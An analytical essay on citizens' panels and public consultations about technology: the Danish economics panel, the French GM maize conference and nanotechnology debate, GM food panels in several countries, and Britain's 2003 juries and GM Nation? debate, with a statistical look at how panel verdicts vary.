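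At first the panel separated its scientific questions from those on ethics and culture, economists answered the technical ones, and many of the experts agreed that economists supply facts and politicians supply values. The separation broke down over the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits for each year of delay. A loss *t* years from now counts today as its full amount divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the rate. Environmental damage of a million kroner in a hundred years counts as about 52,000 kroner today at 3 per cent, and about 2,900 at 6 per cent. Setting *r* therefore means deciding how much weight to give people alive in a hundred years, even if an economist can treat it as a technical parameter.

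The environmental sociologist proposed a rate of zero, knowing that this would wreck the economists' method. The economists had to defend their rates in public, which made their disagreements with one another obvious. A natural scientist pointed out that no economist could price dangers that nobody had yet thought of. One economist answered concerns about uncertainty by saying that "a number is better than no number". Several others blamed the uncertainties on gaps in natural science.

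The panel concluded that environmental economics could be useful under certain conditions. It said that economists should state major uncertainties openly, and that experts from other disciplines should help design and review the analyses. It wanted politicians to set the goals and remain responsible for ethical decisions. The panelists objected to surveys of what people would pay for a better environment, because these treat people more as consumers than as citizens. They wanted economists to agree on a standard for the discount rate, since they feared that officials or analysts might otherwise manipulate the results.

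Blok had no access to the panel's deliberations or to a record of them, and had to use the documents, the public sessions and an interview with the project coordinator to infer which experts had swayed the panel. Some of the inferences are well founded. For instance, parts of the sociologist's testimony reappeared almost word for word in the panel's statement. The coordinator thought the panelists had lost some respect for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to their concerns. Some of the economists complained afterwards that the citizens would not listen.

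Blok reads the conference as evidence that citizens can challenge expert authority. The panelists did challenge it, but with a great deal of help, since the most effective challenges came from a sociologist and a natural scientist who understood the economics well enough to find the value judgments in it. The panelists deserve credit for recognising the importance of these judgments, but there is little sign that they would have found them by themselves. They wanted more kinds of expert to review economic analyses in future, with politicians deciding on the values, and did not ask for lay reviewers.

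### Wynne, Collins and Evans on lay expertise

Some sociologists think lay people can contribute facts as well as values. Their standard example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. The farmers knew things about sheep and local land that government scientists needed but had not asked about. Rain had deposited radioactive caesium on the hills, and the government restricted the movement and sale of sheep. Its scientists expected the problem to pass within weeks because they relied on research into clay soils, which bind caesium. But grass kept absorbing it from the acid, peaty soils of the Cumbrian hills, and restrictions on some farms lasted for decades. When the scientists fenced sheep into small plots for an experiment, the farmers correctly warned that hill sheep lose condition when penned.

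In a 2002 article on the "third wave" of science studies, Harry Collins and Robert Evans accepted this account but drew the narrower conclusion that the farmers deserved a hearing on technical matters because long experience had made them experts, even without certificates. Collins and Evans therefore rejected the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction. They distinguished between people who know enough to contribute to a field, people who know enough to converse with its specialists, and the general public. They argued that the public has every right to take part in the political side of a decision, but that being a citizen does not qualify anyone to settle a technical question. Without some such limit, they feared, there would be no principled way to stop popular opinion from replacing technical judgment.

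Wynne replied that Collins and Evans had taken for granted what the technical question was. In many disputes the public is asking why risk is the question at all, and who stands to gain, rather than offering rival answers to the experts' question about risk. Sheila Jasanoff, another scholar of science and law, added that institutions decide what counts as technical, and that these decisions differ between countries. On this view, the public has to take part early enough to contest the question before experts start answering it.

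Collins and Evans are right that experts should settle a technical question once people have agreed on the question. Whether transposons jump at random is a matter for geneticists, and a vote by the 16 British panelists would have added nothing. But a geneticist has no special authority to decide whether to compare herbicide-resistant crops with organic farming, and an economist has none to decide how much future generations should count. Wynne and Jasanoff are right that these decisions come before the expert work and shape its results.

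The case of the Cumbrian farmers is nevertheless a poor argument for lay panels. They knew more than the scientists because they had spent their lives on those hills, whereas organisers of consensus conferences deliberately choose people with no special knowledge. The case is a better argument for including farmers, who were missing from the German assessment. Even they could have spoken from experience only about weeds, soils and the herbicides they already used, because in 1991 no farmer had spent years growing the new crops commercially.

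## France, 1998 and 2009–10: a conditional yes and a refused debate

France convened its first lay panel on a national technology policy in June 1998. The panel discussed genetically modified crops. The government had already approved one, Bt176, a maize that Ciba-Geigy (later part of Novartis) had engineered to resist insects and a herbicide.

Ciba-Geigy had applied in 1994 to sell the maize throughout the European Union, and had gone through France because French regulators were welcoming. Marris and Joly, who give the fullest account of the affair, report that only France supported the maize when Europe's environment ministers voted in June 1996. Thirteen countries opposed it and one abstained. The European Commission approved it anyway. In February 1997 a centre-right French government allowed companies to import and sell the maize but banned farmers from growing it, which pleased neither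 the industry nor its critics. The chairman of the expert committee that had backed the application resigned the next day.

A left-green coalition took office that spring. In November 1997 it announced, in a single press release, that farmers could grow Bt176 after all and that the government would "launch a public debate" on the Danish model. It would approve no modified crop except maize until the debate was over and studies had shown that there was no risk to the environment. Eight pressure groups, including Greenpeace, accused it of presenting the public with a fait accompli. Industry representatives also thought the timing undermined the conference, but they did not say so publicly.

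The government had reasons to want a pause. The Commission had accepted several other crops that France still had to ratify, and France's inaction was keeping them out of the whole European Union. The Commission and the United States were both pressing France to act. A citizens' conference gave ministers a respectable reason to wait, but only briefly, so the organisers had six months to do work for which the Danish Board of Technology usually allowed a year. The public sessions took place during the football World Cup, which France hosted and won.

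### A conference run by experts

The government handed the conference to OPECST, parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a Socialist deputy and biochemist, was already conducting an inquiry into modified crops for the office, and he added the conference to it. He heard more than 200 witnesses in the inquiry. His earlier hearings supplied the themes that the panel's teachers had to cover and the list from which the panelists chose their experts.

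Danish steering committees might include a trade unionist or someone from a public interest group. Le Déaut's committee consisted of three biologists, a researcher in law and science, and three social scientists. It held no hearing for interest groups, and it hired a marketing agency to recruit the panel. One committee member wrote that an advertisement in the press would have produced "submarines" controlled by pressure groups. Le Déaut at first planned to keep the names of the committee members and the teachers secret, but he published them after environmental groups protested.

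Marris and Joly attribute these choices to a French republican idea of the state as an impartial servant of the public good. On this view, organised interests are partisan, but a university professor, as a servant of the state, can teach biotechnology neutrally. Yet a biologist who decides which themes a course must cover is framing the issue, even when employed by the state. The committee kept interest groups out of the planning but let them testify. Several environmental groups refused to take part, while others gave evidence, as did Novartis, Monsanto, Danone and Nestlé.

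### "Yes, but"

Joly, Marris and Hermitte (2003), in *À la recherche d’une « démocratie technique »*, used video recordings to reconstruct what the panelists thought they were doing. Hermitte had sat on the steering committee, so this is partly an insider's account. At their first meeting the panelists raised the pressure groups' objection unprompted. One asked what was left for them to do, since the government had already authorised the maize. Another wondered whether officials would use the panel as a justification if things went wrong. They also doubted their own right to speak on a subject they knew nothing about.

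The panellists decided that their job was to make the experts argue with one another, because a panel that only collected answers would become a group of amateur experts. They limited opening statements to five minutes and interrupted speakers who became too general or too technical. In a day and a half they questioned 27 experts. *Libération*, a national newspaper, called the panellists discourteous.

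Like the Danish gene therapy panel, the panelists had less success questioning assumptions that the experts shared. Public-sector scientists told them that state research was neutral and served the public, while private research served profit. The panelists accepted this and asked for more state funding to protect research from the influence of multinational companies. But the government had for some time been pushing public scientists to work with those companies, and the scientists who praised independent research had an interest in keeping it well funded.

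The panel wrote for twenty hours, through the night, and presented its report on 22 June. Observers summed it up as "yes, but". The panelists did not oppose modified crops in themselves, but they asked for:

- clear and reliable labels, with the separation and tracing of modified and unmodified products along the whole food chain;
- representatives of society within the regulatory system;
- new laws to establish who is liable for harm that comes to light later;
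- more public research on ecological risks;
- no antibiotic marker genes, which engineers insert so that they can pick out the cells that have taken up a new gene, and which critics feared might spread resistance to bacteria.

"Until these conditions are satisfied", the report also states, "part of the panel believes that a moratorium would be advisable". Campaigners often quoted only the end of the sentence. Inf'OGM, a French information service on modified organisms, lists a moratorium among the panel's demands, as if all the members had wanted one. The panelists discussed a complete moratorium several times without agreeing on it, and the report does not give the number on each side. Several witnesses, including scientists and members of the Green party, had urged them to recommend one.

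The panel said nothing about patents, which had worried the British panel four years earlier. Patents entered the French debate only that summer, after the conference. A panel's conditions evidently depend on what people around it are already arguing about, so they are a weaker guide to lasting public values than they might seem.

### Government policy before and after

| Panel's demand, June 1998 | Government policy, November 1997 | Government policy, July 1998 |
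|---|---|---|
| Labels and traceability | "Precise labelling", in practice the existing European law | Labels and a national traceability system |
| Representatives of society in regulation | An expert committee more open to consumer and environmental groups | More transparent risk assessment |
| Liability law | No measure | No measure |
| Research on ecological risks | A committee to monitor Bt176 | Stronger monitoring |
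| No antibiotic marker genes | Approval of Bt176, which contains one | Decisions case by case |
| Moratorium until the conditions are met (part of the panel) | No new approvals except maize until the debate ends | Two years for oilseed rape and similar crops; approval of two more types of maize |

The two policies are much alike. Senior officials told Marris and Joly that the panel had endorsed the government's position, and they broadly agree that the panel strengthened a policy some people in government had resisted. Joly and colleagues credit the panel with more influence, arguing that many farmers and food companies had dismissed labelling until ordinary citizens made free choice a precondition for modified food. They consider liability the panel's most original point because neither politicians nor campaigners had been discussing it, but the government announced nothing about it.

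The government overruled the panel most clearly on marker genes. Le Déaut recommended banning only those with a bacterial control sequence, a rule that would apparently have covered Bt176. The government rejected even this, arguing that doctors, vets and farmers did far more to spread resistance by using antibiotics. The scientific argument may well have been sound, but the government never put it to the panelists and never replied explicitly to their report.

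By late 1999 public money was funding research into how modified crops might change farming as a whole, including effects that regulators had earlier considered irrelevant. Work on traceability had not gone beyond feasibility studies, and the expert committee included a wider range of scientists but gave the public no larger role. The courts had done more than the conference to keep the maize out of the fields. In September 1998 France's highest administrative court suspended permission to grow Bt176 after environmental groups appealed, and the next year farmers sowed only 74 hectares of modified maize in the whole country. In June 1999 France and four other countries called for a halt to new European approvals and in effect obtained it, citing inadequate labelling and traceability among their reasons. This was close to what part of the panel had wanted, but there is no evidence that ministers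 acted because of the panel.

### The logic of a conditional yes

Politicians and campaigners had expected the panel to either support or oppose modified crops. Marris and Joly point out that anyone who had read the reports of earlier panels abroad would have expected a conditional verdict. Such a verdict has a sound basis, though it can look like a refusal to decide.

If mistakenly approving a crop is nine times as bad as mistakenly refusing it, the threshold for refusal is a 10 per cent chance of danger, and people who put the chance at 15 per cent should refuse. But institutions partly determine how bad a mistaken approval is. If traceability let officials withdraw a bad product quickly, a mistaken approval might be only three times as bad as a mistaken refusal. The threshold would then rise to 25 per cent, and the same people should accept the crop, even though they still put the chance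 of danger at 15 per cent.

By the same reasoning, the answer should still be no if the government does not set up the traceability system. So the panelists who wanted a moratorium until the conditions were met were more consistent than those who listed the same conditions but let the crops go ahead in the meantime, at least if they all regarded the conditions as essential.

Monitoring, by contrast, improves the estimate of the danger, but it is useful only if somebody can still act on the results. A government can end a delay at any time, but nobody can recall a gene that has spread among wild plants, so there is a case for waiting longest with the crops most likely to spread their genes. The government followed this reasoning in July 1998 when it held back oilseed rape and approved maize. However, its moratorium was due to expire after two years even if nobody had learned more about the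 danger. A moratorium tied to conditions gives companies a reason to want the conditions met, but it may never end if the conditions are impossible. The government had set an impossible condition in 1997, when it demanded that studies demonstrate "the absence of risk".

Setting conditions also suits what lay people can judge. The panelists could ask for monitoring and compensation for any damage without knowing how twenty years of modified crops would affect the French countryside.

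Levidow objects that verdicts like this one leave out the question of whether to proceed at all. He argues that such exercises turn participants' questions about who will control the food supply into the "management problems of an inevitable future". The French report partly supports his view. The panelists wrote that multinational companies might make farmers financially dependent on their technology, but none of their main conditions would have prevented this. Labels, which let shoppers avoid a product, don't change a farmer's contract with a seed company. Joly and colleagues concede that the report largely took the technology as given, and they blame the short time that panelists had with the experts. Even so, the panelists did address whether to proceed. They asked whether anyone needed the crops, and they considered calling for a complete halt before deciding against it.

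One panelist quit on learning that genetic engineers move genes between species, and even between kingdoms such as bacteria and plants. Joly and colleagues see a bias here, because only people willing to discuss a technology will sit through a conference about it. Her departure alone could hardly have changed the verdict of a panel of fifteen, but people who would have felt as she did may also have turned down the agency's invitation.

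The greater weakness was that nobody was responsible for checking whether the conditions were met. In the summer of 2001 the French food safety agency disclosed that a significant share of conventional maize seed contained traces of modified material. The European commissioner for health, David Byrne, responded that accidental traces were impossible to control and that people would have to live with them. This removed the free choice on which the panel had insisted, but the panel had disbanded long before and its approval still stood. Joly and colleagues were not surprised that some people then saw the destruction of field trials as legitimate. They wanted the government to be legally required to consider such recommendations and report what it had done about them.

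### The nanotechnology debate of 2009–10

Eleven years after the conference, the French state tried a much larger exercise, a national debate on how to develop and regulate nanotechnology. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, where familiar substances can behave in unfamiliar ways. Seven ministries asked the National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP), which usually dealt with motorways, ports and pipelines, to run the debate. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, it followed from the Grenelle de l'environnement, a national negotiation on environmental policy, and lasted from 15 October 2009 to 24 February 2010.

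The 2009–10 debate had no lay panel and was not meant to reach a verdict. Anyone could attend the meetings, which were planned for 17 dates around the country, whereas the British nanotechnology dialogues of the period recruited small groups. The organisers' most optimistic forecast was 15,000 participants. *Le gouvernement s’engage*, an article in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports 3,216 participants and fewer than ten real exchanges.

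Protesters had disrupted the meetings. The best-known critics were Pièces et Main d'œuvre, a group from Grenoble, where public bodies had spent 193 million euros on a nanotechnology complex called Minatec without first consulting the public. The group's *Débat bidon dans un bunker* ("Sham debate in a bunker"), dated 28 November 2009, announced that the group would not take part in the Grenoble meeting three days later. It described "Faire participer, c'est faire accepter" ("to make people take part is to make them accept") as the motto of the group's opponents. If that is true, critics who speak at such meetings help their opponents, however good their criticism is.

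When protesters stopped a meeting, the speakers moved to another room and continued on camera, while people at home sent in questions. Some of the audience stayed in the hall to watch on a large screen and felt they deserved priority over internet users because they had made the journey. When the organisers had to cancel a meeting, they held a private one instead and broadcast it, which journalists called a debate without a public.

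In parliament, the deputy Sophie Delong complained that extremists had "confiscated" the dialogue in Grenoble, Lille and Orsay, although people had come in large numbers. Noël Mamère, a Green deputy, interrupted to say that the debate had been rigged (Assemblée nationale).

### The charge of engineered consent

Mamère, the protesters and the pressure groups of 1998 were making versions of one argument, which runs as follows:

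1. The sponsor has already taken the decision that matters.
2. The sponsor also chooses the question, the teachers and the speakers, so participants can influence only the details.
3. By taking part, they nevertheless make the decision look legitimate.
4. People who oppose the decision should therefore stay away.

In both cases, there is strong evidence that the state made important decisions before consulting the public. In 1998 the government authorised the maize before it recruited any panelists, though it left decisions on other crops open. The best evidence on nanotechnology comes from the CNDP's own president, Philippe Deslandes. He wrote in its *Rapport d’activité 2009 ⁄ 2010* (2010) that the state had already created Minatec and launched a national programme called Nano-Innov, so the essential question, whether to develop nanotechnology, seemed "overtaken or already settled". He added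 that the public had been informed more than it had debated.

The organisers had less control than the argument requires. Experts planned the 1998 conference from start to finish, but the biotechnology companies followed it with trepidation and seemed relieved when the panel did not take a stronger line on a moratorium. They would have had nothing to fear if the result had been certain. For 2009, Pièces et Main d'œuvre reported that the organisers had drawn up 147 likely questions in advance and ruled out subjects such as synthetic biology and transhumanism. It also quoted the environment minister, Jean-Louis Borloo, as saying in the introductory film that the question was not whether to be for or against. Listing likely questions is ordinary preparation, but Borloo's remark is more damaging because it excludes what the protesters wanted to discuss. But 51 organisations and groups published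 written submissions, and anyone could come and speak against the technology without the organisers' approval.

Participation lent the government legitimacy in 1998, as the officials' comments show. But the panel also gave critics a public list of conditions by which to judge the government, and Joly and colleagues used it that way after the seed disclosures of 2001. Opposition to modified crops hardened in those years. The conference did not produce consent, though ministers may still have intended it to.

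Their motives are hard to establish. Pièces et Main d'œuvre's *Aujourd'hui le nanomonde 16* quotes Magali Bicaïs, who had worked in a France Telecom research laboratory, on the study of "social acceptability". She explained that researchers in this field now ask what citizens will refuse to put up with, rather than what they need or want. A company or a ministry could use a public debate to find this out. Jean Bergougnoux, who chaired the nanotechnology debate, gave a different account in Le Quotidien du Médecin's interview *Discuter avant qu’il ne soit trop tard*. He said that after Chernobyl, contaminated blood, asbestos and modified crops, the state no longer wanted the French to be able to say that it ignored their opinion when it made decisions. A government might say this whether it meant to listen or only wanted to appear to.

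A better test is whether the sponsor states beforehand what it will do if the panel says no. In 1998 the French government announced that the panel would write a report and that the press would cover it, but did not say what ministers would do next.

Deslandes replied to the protesters that the debate had taken place in spite of them. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Espoirs et malheurs de la démocratie sanitaire*, he cited 1,175 media items, about half of which dealt with the substance, and the wide range of opinions the organisers had collected. The environmental federation France Nature Environnement, which had been asking for a partial moratorium since 2006, agreed that ordinary people had begun talking about nanotechnology. These claims about publicity are reasonable, but they do not address the complaint that the main decision had come first.

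The complaint also doesn't justify stopping other people's meetings. Anyone who believes that participation amounts to acceptance can stay at home, as Pièces et Main d'œuvre said it would in Grenoble. The disruption kept the ministries from claiming public approval, but it also prevented anyone from finding out whether a well-informed public would have refused.

Deslandes concluded that a debate must come while other options are still possible, and quoted the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on environmental information and participation, in support. The CNDP was then holding a debate on a new nuclear reactor at Penly, in Normandy, which the government's investment plan already scheduled to open in 2017.

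## Genetically modified food, 1999 to 2003: the same technology before different panels

Genetically modified food offers the best chance to check whether separate panels agree, because organisers put it before more of them than any other technology of the period. In March 1999 alone, lay panels in Denmark, Canada and Australia reported on it. In 2003 three English juries heard evidence about it within a few months of one another, while the British government ran a national debate. The organisers used different questions and witnesses, so it can be hard to tell why panels disagreed, and those that agreed may have done so only because they heard the same arguments.

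### Denmark, Canada and Australia in March 1999

The 14 members of the Danish panel, which met from 12 to 15 March, did not want a complete ban. Gakhal and Chen (2020) report in *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* that the members saw few or no direct advantages in the modified foods of the time, but thought that advantages might come later. They asked for very strict regulation, and for more public research so that the authorities would know as much as the manufacturers they regulated. They also wanted developing countries to have good access to modified plants, which suggests that they were not hostile to the technology.

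The Canadian panel met at the University of Calgary, where a plant breeder told the conference that genetic engineering probably makes the same sorts of changes as traditional breeding (*Citizens' panel grapples with biotech food*, The Western Producer, 1999). The 15 panelists' recommendations still included a national code of ethics for food biotechnology, alternatives to antibiotic marker genes, and a review of patent law (Duckworth, *Suggestions for safer biotech*, 1999).

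In Australia, 14 panelists cross-examined 13 experts, then wrote until dawn to produce a unanimous report, the most demanding of the three. *Label gene food, says jury* (Smith, 1999) describes how they rejected "substantial equivalence", the principle that a modified food counts as equivalent to the ordinary one if nobody can tell them apart by chemical composition, flavour or other physical properties. The panelists saw that this definition ignored how a food was made, which may matter to a shopper with a religious objection even when two bottles of oil are chemically identical. They were also taking sides in a current dispute, since the food authority was pressing to exempt refined products such as vegetable oil from labelling.

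| | Denmark | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Full information for consumers | An effective labelling policy | Labels on all modified food |
| Regulation | Strict risk assessment and efficient controls | An independent, publicly funded advisory committee | A new statutory authority that deliberates in public |
| Corporate power | Rules to prevent monopolies | Government monitoring as control of the food industry becomes more concentrated | An official inquiry into multinational monopolies |
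| Pause | No complete ban | None among the listed recommendations | No new commercial releases until the new regulator and labels are in place |

The Australian entries on monopolies and the pause come from a summary that Renouf (1999) sent out the day after the conference. The summary adds a third condition for ending the pause, a clear national position on the international biosafety agreement then under negotiation. According to newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that promotes citizens' panels, the panelists also wanted companies to pay a substantial licence fee to fund the regulator and insure against harm. Like the French panel's conditions from the year before, this would have made a mistaken approval less damaging. The national science agency, CSIRO (1999), called the report "sensible, well-considered and valuable", though the panel had asked for a halt to new releases.

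In *Publics at the technology table* (2001), Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck compared the three conferences and concluded that the Danish model "travels well". Einsiedel had convened the Calgary conference, as a witness told the House of Commons of Canada, so she was partly judging her own work. The panels' recommendations still give the conclusion some support, because lay people in all three countries produced specific and broadly similar advice.

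This agreement is stronger evidence on some subjects than on others. Labels are easy to agree on, because people can support them whether or not they would eat modified food. The shared worry about corporate power is more informative, since it has little to do with whether the food is safe. But a few multinational companies were selling the same crops around the world, and their critics made much the same case everywhere, so the three panels' judgments were not independent. The panels split on the question most likely to divide people, whether to call a temporary halt, which only the Australians supported.

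### Norway and the purpose of a panel

An earlier Norwegian panel had gone further. Its 16 members, aged 18 to 72, thought there was "no need for genetically modified food in Norway today", because ordinary food was good, varied and easy to get. They offered the rest of their advice in case "developments nevertheless move in that direction". *Fast Salmon and Technoburgers* (National Committees for Research Ethics, 1997) contains the full report.

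The Norwegians had noticed that ecologists were more worried about the environment than genetic engineers were, and found it natural to give the ecologists more weight. This was a sensible way to handle the disagreement, since the effects of releasing a plant are closer to ecology than to genetic engineering. The Norwegians also believed there was time to wait. Experts had told them that no modified products were on sale in Norway, so waiting would not take any product off the market.

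Norwegian law helps to explain why they began with need. One aim of the Gene Technology Act of 1993 was to ensure that the technology was used in ways that were socially justifiable and consistent with sustainable development. The British panel of 1994 had also asked why anybody needed the technology, but Britain had no such law.

In *Democracy at its best*, Nielsen, Lassen and Sandøe (2007) compare the Norwegian conference with those in France and Denmark. They object that evaluators usually assume consensus conferences have the same goals everywhere. People in the three countries had quite different ideas about the purpose of participation, how much lay knowledge should count beside technical expertise, and the lay person's role. Nielsen and colleagues trace these differences to different notions of what makes a decision democratically legitimate.

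This is compatible with Einsiedel's conclusion, because a procedure can work well in several countries while serving a different purpose in each. But the difference in purpose makes verdicts harder to compare. Panelists who think they should advise on whether society needs a product may say it isn't needed, while panelists with the same opinions who think they should set the terms for its use may accept it with conditions.

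### Panels and governing elites

Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues (2009), in *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics*, studied panels on genetically modified food in France, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Switzerland. They found that the panels' recommendations were almost always more precautionary than the outlook common among governing elites. They call this outlook "Promethean": a confidence that technology will keep bringing growth and solve the problems it creates.

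Dryzek and colleagues think the difference has structural causes. One likely cause is that ministers, unlike panelists, have to answer for trade and investment, as the French government did when Brussels and Washington pressed it to approve crops. The finding raises the question of why governments pay for panels that will predictably be more cautious than they are. If a panel's advice has little effect on policy, the panel can do little to make that policy legitimate. Dryzek and colleagues think governments can avoid this problem where politicians have already accepted that economic growth has to respect environmental limits, and they give Denmark as an example.

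Part of the pattern follows from governments' initial positions. When ministers already favour a crop, a panel has little room to be more permissive, and attaching any conditions makes it count as more precautionary. A panel convened by a government that wanted to refuse approval would be a better test. The comparison also does not show that panelists were more cautious than other citizens, who may have disagreed with the government just as much.

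### Three English juries, 2003

In April 2003 the Food Standards Agency, Britain's food regulator, convened a citizens' jury of 15 people in Slough, west of London. FoodNavigator's *FSA jury finds GM foods 'not guilty'* gives the question as "should GM foods be available to buy in the UK?" Over three days the jurors, who included a taxi driver, an accountant and a minister of religion, heard witnesses from Friends of the Earth, the seed company Bayer CropScience, the supermarket Sainsbury's and the Consumers' Association. After deliberating for two hours, the jurors voted 9 to 6 in favour of sale. The majority cited confidence in safety measures, freedom of choice and the wish not to fall behind other countries. All 15 wanted clear labels and monitoring.

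Two other juries, in Newcastle upon Tyne and St Albans, met simultaneously and heard evidence over six weeks that summer. Greenpeace, Unilever, the Co-operative Group and the Consumers' Association funded them jointly, which made it harder to accuse the organisers of serving one side. In September both juries concluded that Britain should keep its moratorium on growing modified crops commercially. But according to the news report *GM moratorium 'should continue'*, their 30 members would accept modified crops that helped farmers use fewer chemicals, and thought conventional farming was currently just as damaging as the crops might be.

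The three juries agreed that farmers should not yet grow modified crops. Two supported a moratorium, and the Slough jurors said unanimously that more time was needed before planting began. Slough's vote in favour was about selling modified food, but newspaper readers could easily have concluded that one jury had approved the technology and two had rejected it. Somebody could support both verdicts without contradiction, because shops can sell imported modified food even if no British farmer grows it, and shoppers can avoid labelled food, whereas farmers cannot keep out pollen from neighbouring fields.

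The different questions explain only part of the conflict. The Newcastle and St Albans juries thought that too little was known about the effects on health, and also wanted the government to keep modified food off sale. Six of the Slough jurors might have agreed, but the other nine had voted for the opposite. The longer hearings, different witnesses or different sponsors could explain this, and nobody can tell which mattered most. Controlled experiments, in which researchers change only the briefing, are a better way to find out.

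### The dispute over the agency's announcement

According to the headline of the agency's press release of 7 April, the jury had decided that British shops should be able to sell GM food. The release left out the Slough jurors' unanimous view on growing GM crops. It mentioned only that "a number of jurors" had concerns about long-term safety, ethics and the environmental impact of growing the crops. Sue Mayer, director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, had testified to the jury. When she received the full report a month later, she found that all the jurors had wanted more time to understand the long-term environmental effects. They had added that growing the crops would be irreversible and might eventually reduce choice. In GeneWatch UK's *Food Standards Agency hides unanimous findings of citizens' jury* (2003), Mayer accused the agency of caring more about spin than facts.

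The agency called the allegations bogus in The Grocer, a trade magazine. It pointed out that the jurors had presented their conclusions in a live internet broadcast to more than 1,000 viewers, and that every juror had then agreed the wording of the press release. The agency had also published the conclusions in its board papers and discussed them at a public meeting.

"Hides" is too strong for something the agency put in its board papers. The environment was outside its remit, so the agency had a reason to lead with the answer to its own question. But "a number of jurors" is misleading when all fifteen agreed, even if the jurors accepted the phrase at the end of a long weekend. The government was about to decide whether farmers could grow the crops, and the jury's unanimous advice on that decision deserved more prominence than a divided vote on a different question.

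### How often panels disagree by chance

Panels that answer the same question after the same briefing will still sometimes disagree, just because of who happens to be on them. Suppose that 60 per cent of a population would favour a technology after studying it. Organisers draw 15 people at random, and each votes independently. A majority votes against the technology if seven or fewer are in favour, which has a probability of

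Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(15 − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 7, ≈ 0.213.

So about 21 per cent of such panels would reject a technology that most people would accept. If organisers convene two panels, the chance that one accepts and the other rejects is 2 × 0.213 × 0.787, or about 34 per cent. With 101 people on each panel, only about 2 per cent of panels would reject the technology, and two panels would disagree about 4 per cent of the time.

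A vote of 9 to 6 is therefore weak evidence about the public. It is only about 3.4 times as likely if 60 per cent of people are in favour as it is if 60 per cent are against. The unanimous request for labels is much stronger evidence, because a random panel of 15 would make one less than one time in twenty if fewer than about 82 per cent of people wanted labels. The agency based its headline on the vote, which could easily have gone the other way with another 15 people, and left out the request for labels, which another panel would probably have made too.

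The model leaves out most of what distinguishes a panel from a small opinion poll. Jurors talk to one another, so their votes are not independent. If the 15 jurors formed five groups of three that each voted together, the chance of a majority against would rise from 21 to about 32 per cent, and two panels would disagree about 43 per cent of the time. A persuasive juror can also produce a unanimous vote that is weak evidence of what the population thinks. But organisers usually balance a panel by age, sex and occupation, which somewhat reduces the variation between panels if these characteristics are related to opinion.

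The model also assumes that everyone invited will come and that the briefing is fair. If either assumption is false, adding people to the panel does not correct the problem.

### GM Nation?

The government's own debate showed that having many participants helps little when they select themselves. It began with a 2001 report by the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body with members on several sides of the dispute. The Commission wanted a wide public discussion before ministers decided whether farmers could grow modified crops commercially. Margaret Beckett, the responsible minister, agreed in July 2002 and promised to listen. She also ordered separate reviews of the science and the economics.

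*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the official evaluators of the "GM Nation?" debate, describes it in detail. Before writing any materials, the organisers held nine workshops in November 2002 to learn how people thought about the subject. The debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003, with six large national meetings, about 40 regional ones and, by the contractors' estimate, more than 600 local ones. Perhaps 20,000 people attended in all, although none of the jurors in Newcastle and St Albans had heard of the debate before they joined.

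Participants returned more than 36,500 questionnaires, on paper or through the website. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reports that 54 per cent of respondents never wanted modified crops grown in Britain, 18 per cent would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances.

A random sample of that size would be accurate to within about half a percentage point, but people who fill in a form about modified crops, or give up an evening to discuss them, tend to have strong views already. To check the results, the evaluators used a survey by the polling company MORI, which interviewed 1,363 people at home between July and September. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 per cent opposed modified food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. Nick Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, concluded that outright opposition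 was "probably lower than indicated in many of the GM Nation? findings", according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. He added that the survey confirmed the widespread concern about risk, and 85 per cent of respondents thought too little was known about long-term effects on health. Most of the public therefore shared the caution that Dryzek and colleagues found in panels.

The same survey gives another reason to read verdicts closely. It found that 27 per cent of people said modified food was acceptable, twice the share who said they supported it. A person can tolerate a product without supporting it, and the Slough jurors had to decide only whether shops should be allowed to sell it.

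### The closed groups and the government's reply

The organisers had foreseen that activists would dominate the open meetings, so they recruited 77 people for ten closed discussion groups, which they called "narrow but deep". Lezaun and Soneryd (2007) report in *Consulting citizens* that recruiters turned away anyone who had recently worked in biotechnology, journalism, public relations or a campaign group concerned with the subject, and accepted farmers only if they claimed to have a completely open mind. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings members read the official material, looked for more information themselves and kept diaries.

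By the second meeting, most members had become more worried about modified crops. Fewer answered "don't know", and the more they learned, the more likely they were to think that important knowledge was missing. This counts against the idea that people oppose modified crops because they know too little. The evidence is modest, because the groups had only 77 members and nobody gave the questionnaire twice to a similar group that had not studied the subject. Opinion outside the groups was moving the other way. Opposition in MORI's polls fell from 56 per cent in February to 46 per cent in June and 36 per cent by late summer, while the share with no view either way grew.

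The organisers and the government called the closed groups a "control" on the open meetings. In an experiment, a control group differs from the others in one respect, but these groups differed in both who took part and what they did. Comparing them with the open meetings therefore cannot separate the effect of who took part from the effect of the two weeks of study.

Lezaun and Soneryd criticise the screening for treating people without opinions as the only legitimate public. The organisers assumed that ordinary people rarely thought about modified crops, and inferred that anybody who came to a meeting about them was not ordinary. The criticism is partly right, because a cross-section of Britain would have included a few campaigners and some farmers who had made up their minds. But the open meetings were much less representative than the closed groups, which provided the only record of how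 less committed people reacted to the evidence.

Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues call GM Nation? innovative but seriously flawed overall, and blame political pressure, a shortage of time and money, and a lack of expertise in designing such events. The Steering Board could not afford an evaluation. Rowe and colleagues had to prompt the Board for a list of objectives before they could judge whether it had met them.

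Ministers replied in March 2004 with a single document that covered the public debate and the two expert reviews. This let them answer the public's concerns with the experts' findings, and they concluded that existing regulation could deal with most of those concerns. They relied on the closed groups to argue that the public was less hostile than the open meetings had suggested. They wrote that the predominant feeling in the groups was uncertainty, largely because members "felt uninformed". Members had grown more worried as they became better informed, but ministers drew no conclusion from this.

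## United States, 2008: human enhancement and what panelists learned

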